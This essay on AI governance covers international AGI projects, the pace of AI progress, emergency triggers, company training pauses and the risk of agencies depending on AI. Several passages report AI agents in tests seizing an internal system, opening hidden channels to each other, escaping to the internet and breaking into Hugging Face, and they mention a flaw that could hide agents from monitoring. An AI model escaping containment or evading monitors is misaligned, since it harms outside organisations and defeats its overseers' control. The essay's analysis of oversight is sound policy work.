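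Forethought argued against a single central AI project mainly because it would concentrate power. With no competitors, there would be fewer outside experts who could expose wrongdoing or find a secret loyalty in the AI. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, and working more closely with the US government would make a coup easier. Its founders could let many companies adapt the model and compete to sell it, but that access would last only as long as the project kept the policy, whereas competing developers sell access because they need customers. The researchers had seen no plan robust enough to stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful, and they cautioned against being very confident that centralisation would be good.

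Just over a year later, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project, which seems to contradict this verdict. This is partly because the later proposal would divide control among several governments. But the paper lists concentration of power among its main doubts about whether an international project would be better than well-regulated private companies.

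A narrower monopoly might help. Another part of Forethought's series suggests that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI that does AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. The draft treaty partly takes this approach. Members could train models without approval up to 10^27 FLOP, which is 1,000 times the upper limit in the MIRI draft. Above that, they would need approval and would have to show that the model could do little to automate AI research. Companies would keep much of their business if the dangerous abilities can be separated from the useful ones.

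### The countries left outside

Countries left out of a project that might come to rule the world would all have a reason to stop it. Forethought expects that they could steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the data centres. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race can start one. Their warning applies here too, since Beijing could easily see an AGI monopoly held by an alliance of America's friends as a bid for permanent dominance.

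To encourage cooperation, Forethought proposes that countries in good standing get cheap but restricted access to the AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought also proposes inviting China to join later, and leaving Taiwan out of the founding members to make that easier, despite Taiwan's importance to the chip supply.

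China would get little for giving up its own attempt. Half of the 10% of equity reserved for cooperating countries would be divided equally among them, and the other half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would receive a little under 1% of the equity, while the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would have 52%. China could buy more, but the two-thirds rules would let the founders make every major decision without it.

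The promise about sovereignty is also hard to believe, because the plan is meant to deal with a project that nobody could force to keep its promises. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might enable states to make binding commitments, but China would have to decide whether to trust the project before the AGI existed.

Bostrom suggests letting China buy a substantial part of the leading company. He doubts this would make America's rivals abandon their own efforts at present, though it might make those efforts less urgent. He thinks a share in the winner's profits could help persuade a rival to step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of extinction. China would still have to trust the United States not to confiscate its shares in a crisis.

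Admitting China as a founder would answer this objection better than compensation would. A UN-led project could include China this way and would have more legitimacy, but Forethought considers it less feasible and fears deadlock in the Security Council. Such a project would also give authoritarian governments some control over superintelligence and require all its members to share the secrets they most want to keep from one another.

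### Why would the United States share a lead?

The United States has most of the leading AI companies, and its president opposes "globalist" control of superintelligence. Forethought replies that its plan asks very little of the United States, which would make the daily decisions and give its allies a say in only a few. In return, it would get money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. The money could matter, because Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

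Allies also have leverage that they lacked in the 1960s. European governments considered building a rival to Intelsat then but realised they did not have the technology. Today, advanced chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Allies could refuse to supply such equipment, close their markets to American AI, or start their own programme, an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought accepts that many of these threats are far from anything governments would consider now, but thinks they would become more likely if leaders believed that superintelligence was close and that they might lose all their power to whoever built it.

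That belief could also make the United States less willing to share. A government may welcome help paying for AI if it expects the technology to be as important as electricity, but may want to keep it for itself if it expects AI to decide who rules the world. Forethought thinks the second expectation makes an international project more likely, because the United States would pay more to secure its suppliers and its allies would do more to be included. But if allies threatened to withhold chipmaking machines, they could push the United States to build its own, which would weaken the allies' bargaining position within a few years.

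American companies might resist as well. Bostrom points out that they would rather run their own AGI programmes than work as contractors for an international body, and that his model would require far fewer changes from them. But his model also does less to stop them from racing, unless governments merge them into one company, which would bring back the problems of a monopoly.

The other democracies can act before the United States makes an offer. Forethought suggests that a small group of them agree on common terms in advance, as the Europeans did when they negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc. If the American government suddenly wanted partners, perhaps after a serious accident, it would then face a prepared coalition instead of eight countries competing for its favour.

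## Can public institutions act fast enough?

Democracies that agree on common terms before an accident will need less time to respond after one, but they may not have much. The EU's AI Act took about 39 months to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

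### How far AI moves in 39 months

METR tracks AI progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's January 2026 estimates show the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, which METR updated on 20 November with longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

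A horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. With a doubling time of four months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(39/4), or about 860, during the 39 months it took to make the AI Act. The last column of the table uses the 28 months that governments needed for the Montreal Protocol, a quicker agreement to protect the ozone layer.

| Doubling time | Growth in 39 months | Growth in 28 months |
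|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 48-fold | 16-fold |
| 4 months | 860-fold | 128-fold |
| 3.6 months | 1,800-fold | 220-fold |
| 89 days | 10,000-fold | 760-fold |

A model that starts with a one-hour horizon would reach just over a working week at the slowest rate and about five months of full-time work at the four-month rate.

These sums are only an illustration, partly because long tasks are hard to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had before November. That set had 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In March METR estimated that correcting for errors in task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60%. The new set covers longer tasks, though Kinniment,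 Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

A task that takes 860 times as long is also not 860 times as hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

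Real work is messier than a test, and Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than METR's chart, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which is far from reliably completing tasks that take a working week. But in March they had completed only 23%, so progress on real work is also fast.

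Governments do not need to match these growth rates. A duty to report a break-in within two days is as useful for a model with a one-month horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon. Problems arise when a law names a particular technology or number, or when legislators start work on it only after the danger is obvious.

### Twenty-eight months for the ozone layer

In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty took effect in January 1989.

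Governments could move this quickly because much of the slow work was already done. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned about CFCs in 1974, the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and governments had signed a framework convention on the ozone layer two months before the 1985 paper. The agreement came 13 years after the first warning.

The industry also helped. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave poorer members ten extra years to comply. It required only a 50% cut at first, but a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits for everyone without a new treaty. By 1992, members had agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs by 1996.

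AI has a similarly small number of advanced chipmakers, but no substitute would earn the companies as much as frontier AI does, and no instrument shows the danger as plainly as the ozone measurements did. Governments can nonetheless copy the order of work by setting up the inspectorate, defining an incident and testing the monitoring devices now, while they still disagree about the limit.

### Deciding before the emergency

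If institutions agree on a trigger in advance, they don't have to argue later about whether things are bad enough to act. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and did so four times in March 2020. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a comparable rule that OpenAI adopted last summer. When its monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

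This rule is useful because it calls for a pause when there is doubt. On 27 June, before the rule existed, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about agents misusing an internal system. They advised that there was no need to stop the test, and two weeks later agents broke into Hugging Face.

Whoever sets the threshold that triggers action can also change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document after finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The new rules may well be stricter, but the company could also loosen a threshold once a model reaches it. A threshold written into law would be harder to change, though developers could still tune their models to stay just below it.

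It is also difficult to choose a measure for the trigger. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal but pointed out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and is hard to compare between companies. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although they are almost three years apart. A trigger based on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

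The speed of AI research would be a more direct measure, and OpenAI wants a law requiring companies to report indicators of it. But even inspectors with good access struggle to measure it. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying that the material could help competitors. If a law required a slowdown once progress reached twice its earlier speed, Anthropic could dispute that it had reached the limit, and nobody outside the company could settle the dispute.

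Standing emergency powers let officials respond to events that no predefined trigger covers. An official could order a data centre to shut down tonight, under a law that legislators passed calmly years earlier. The danger is that the state of emergency never ends. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and for more than four decades presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Donald Trump did in 2019.

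Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. Every extension after the first needs the support of 60% of the members, and courts can rule on whether the declaration was valid. Making later renewals harder is a better model for AI, where the danger might last for years and a government could honestly believe at every renewal that it still needed the power.

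Regulators can save more time if the law lets them change technical limits themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, but the European Parliament and the national governments have at least three months to object, and either can revoke this power. Companies will lobby for looser limits in technical meetings that few journalists attend. Legislators could therefore let regulators tighten a limit alone but require a public vote to loosen one. A limit would also have to apply to every developer, so that officials could not use it to punish one company.

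A pause gives extra time when none of these arrangements is ready. A developer can abuse it by carrying on in secret, or a government can prolong it to protect a favoured company. A pause helps only if somebody uses the time to make decisions, and the company pauses of 2026 are a mixed example of this.

### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI's first pause in testing was too short. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test took control of an internal software store and kept it until OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July. Tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that the agents were passing messages to one another, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 8 July, agents found another way to pass messages and reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training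 may have inadvertently reinforced some of this behaviour, which repairs to the software store could not have fixed.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began containment the next day. It stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in research, then restored these abilities in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

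On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins that had occurred at three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, at least three months earlier. On 31 August, it reported that after the break-ins it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI reacted much faster the second time. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that day. It had teams of agents attack its own defences, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports.

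| Pause | How soon after the cause | Who decided | Outside checks | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Containment 9 days after the attack began | OpenAI | METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour | Stricter monitoring; another escape in September |
| Anthropic, summer | At least 3 months from the earliest tests to disclosure | Anthropic | None required before restarting | METR later studied the company's research speed |
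| OpenAI, September | Same day | OpenAI | None required before restarting | Training resumed on 1 October; public told on 23 October |

A company can stop these systems within a day because it runs the computers, which no legislature could have done. But the same company also decided when it was safe to restart them. The public learned of OpenAI's October restart 22 days late. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden the actions of hundreds of agents from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

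OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, which is short relative to the pace of progress. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, 25 days is about a fifth of a doubling, so even a complete stop would have left OpenAI's models with a horizon only about 13% shorter. This makes short pauses easier to ask for. Safeguards can still be expensive, since OpenAI described "great cost and delays" from its security work and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored.

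Governments made little use of the September pause. Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on its ninth day, and the accord gave no public body a say in when training could resume. A simple law could require an inspector's approval before a company resumes training after a serious loss of control. If the inspector did not answer within, say, 14 days, the company could go ahead, so an understaffed agency could not block it forever. The requirement would have to be triggered by the incident rather than the pause, because otherwise companies would avoid it by never pausing.

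### Letting AI do the slow work

AI could shorten some of the steps that make governments slow. It can search millions of logs for signs of an escape, compare drafts of a treaty, or summarise what thousands of people think of a proposed rule. In 2025 the Scottish government used Consult, a tool built by the British government, to sort more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures. The British government reported that the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials. For a later review of the water industry, the tool sorted about 50,000 responses in around two hours, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results.

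Sorting responses into themes is a modest task, and people can check the results. The evidence that AI helps with broader work is weaker. In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants, users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own staff's use of Copilot and found no robust evidence that the saved time made them more productive. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write laws and forecast that it would legislate 70% faster.

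Advice on foreign policy needs judgement as well as speed. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, gave seven language models 400 diplomatic and military scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others, and their advice depended on which country they were advising. These models are now old, and responding to a written scenario differs from negotiating. But METR's November tests of newer models suggest that judgement still lags behind. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

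These trials and the Habermas Machine's results support using AI to find problems, draft options and look for common ground. None of the trials tested whether AI helps rival governments reach a better agreement, and none gives a good reason to let AI make the decision.

### How help could turn into rule

Officials could still come to rely on AI so much that it makes the decisions in practice. Suppose a safety agency uses AI to monitor developers and receives 1,000 alerts a day. If each alert takes an official ten minutes to check, the agency needs about 21 officials working eight-hour days. If the number of alerts then grows tenfold while staffing stays the same, the officials will have one minute for each alert and will approve almost everything the AI recommends.

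The agency could hire another 190 people, but a second AI to sort the alerts would be cheaper and faster. Every year without a disaster would make the extra staff harder to justify. Other ministries might buy the same system because it gives the best advice, and so might the foreign governments they negotiate with. One AI would then help decide what counts as an emergency, which company to inspect and what each side should concede in negotiations. Parliament could still overrule the AI, but would have nobody able to judge when to do so.

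Nobody in this example chose to install a single dominant AI. The system would not strictly be one, because the law would still let people override it, but a right that nobody is able to use gives little protection. The outcome would have come mostly from pressure to act faster, so it matters how institutions speed up.

AI companies are already becoming dependent on their own models. OpenAI expects its models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. It also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A ministry that valued its AI adviser this highly would find it very hard to switch the adviser off.

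### Keeping the ability to refuse

If ministries bought AI advice from several companies, no one company's model could quietly steer them all. The differences that Jensen and colleagues found suggest that a second model can expose a bias in the first. But different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even if they don't collude. When they disagree, someone has to be competent to judge between them.

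Requiring a person to confirm irreversible acts is more promising, as long as the list of such acts is short. It might include launching an attack, releasing a model's files, or giving an AI system control of another agency. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He had time to think, some knowledge of his own, and a source of information other than the warning system. An official who sees only the AI's summary lacks that knowledge and a second source, and may also lack the time. Confirmation also fails to protect anyone when delay causes irreversible harm, such as when an escaped model is copying itself.

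Being able to withdraw an AI's powers offers the broadest protection, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a particular bad decision. The AI Act's rule on technical limits is a good legal model, but an agency also needs staff who can do the work once the AI's powers are withdrawn. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it, because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. A safety agency could work without its AI for one week every few months and compare its decisions with those the AI would have recommended. This would cost money and slow the agency down during those weeks. Legislators could require agencies to pass this exercise before using AI more widely, so an agency that failed would have to train or hire people first.
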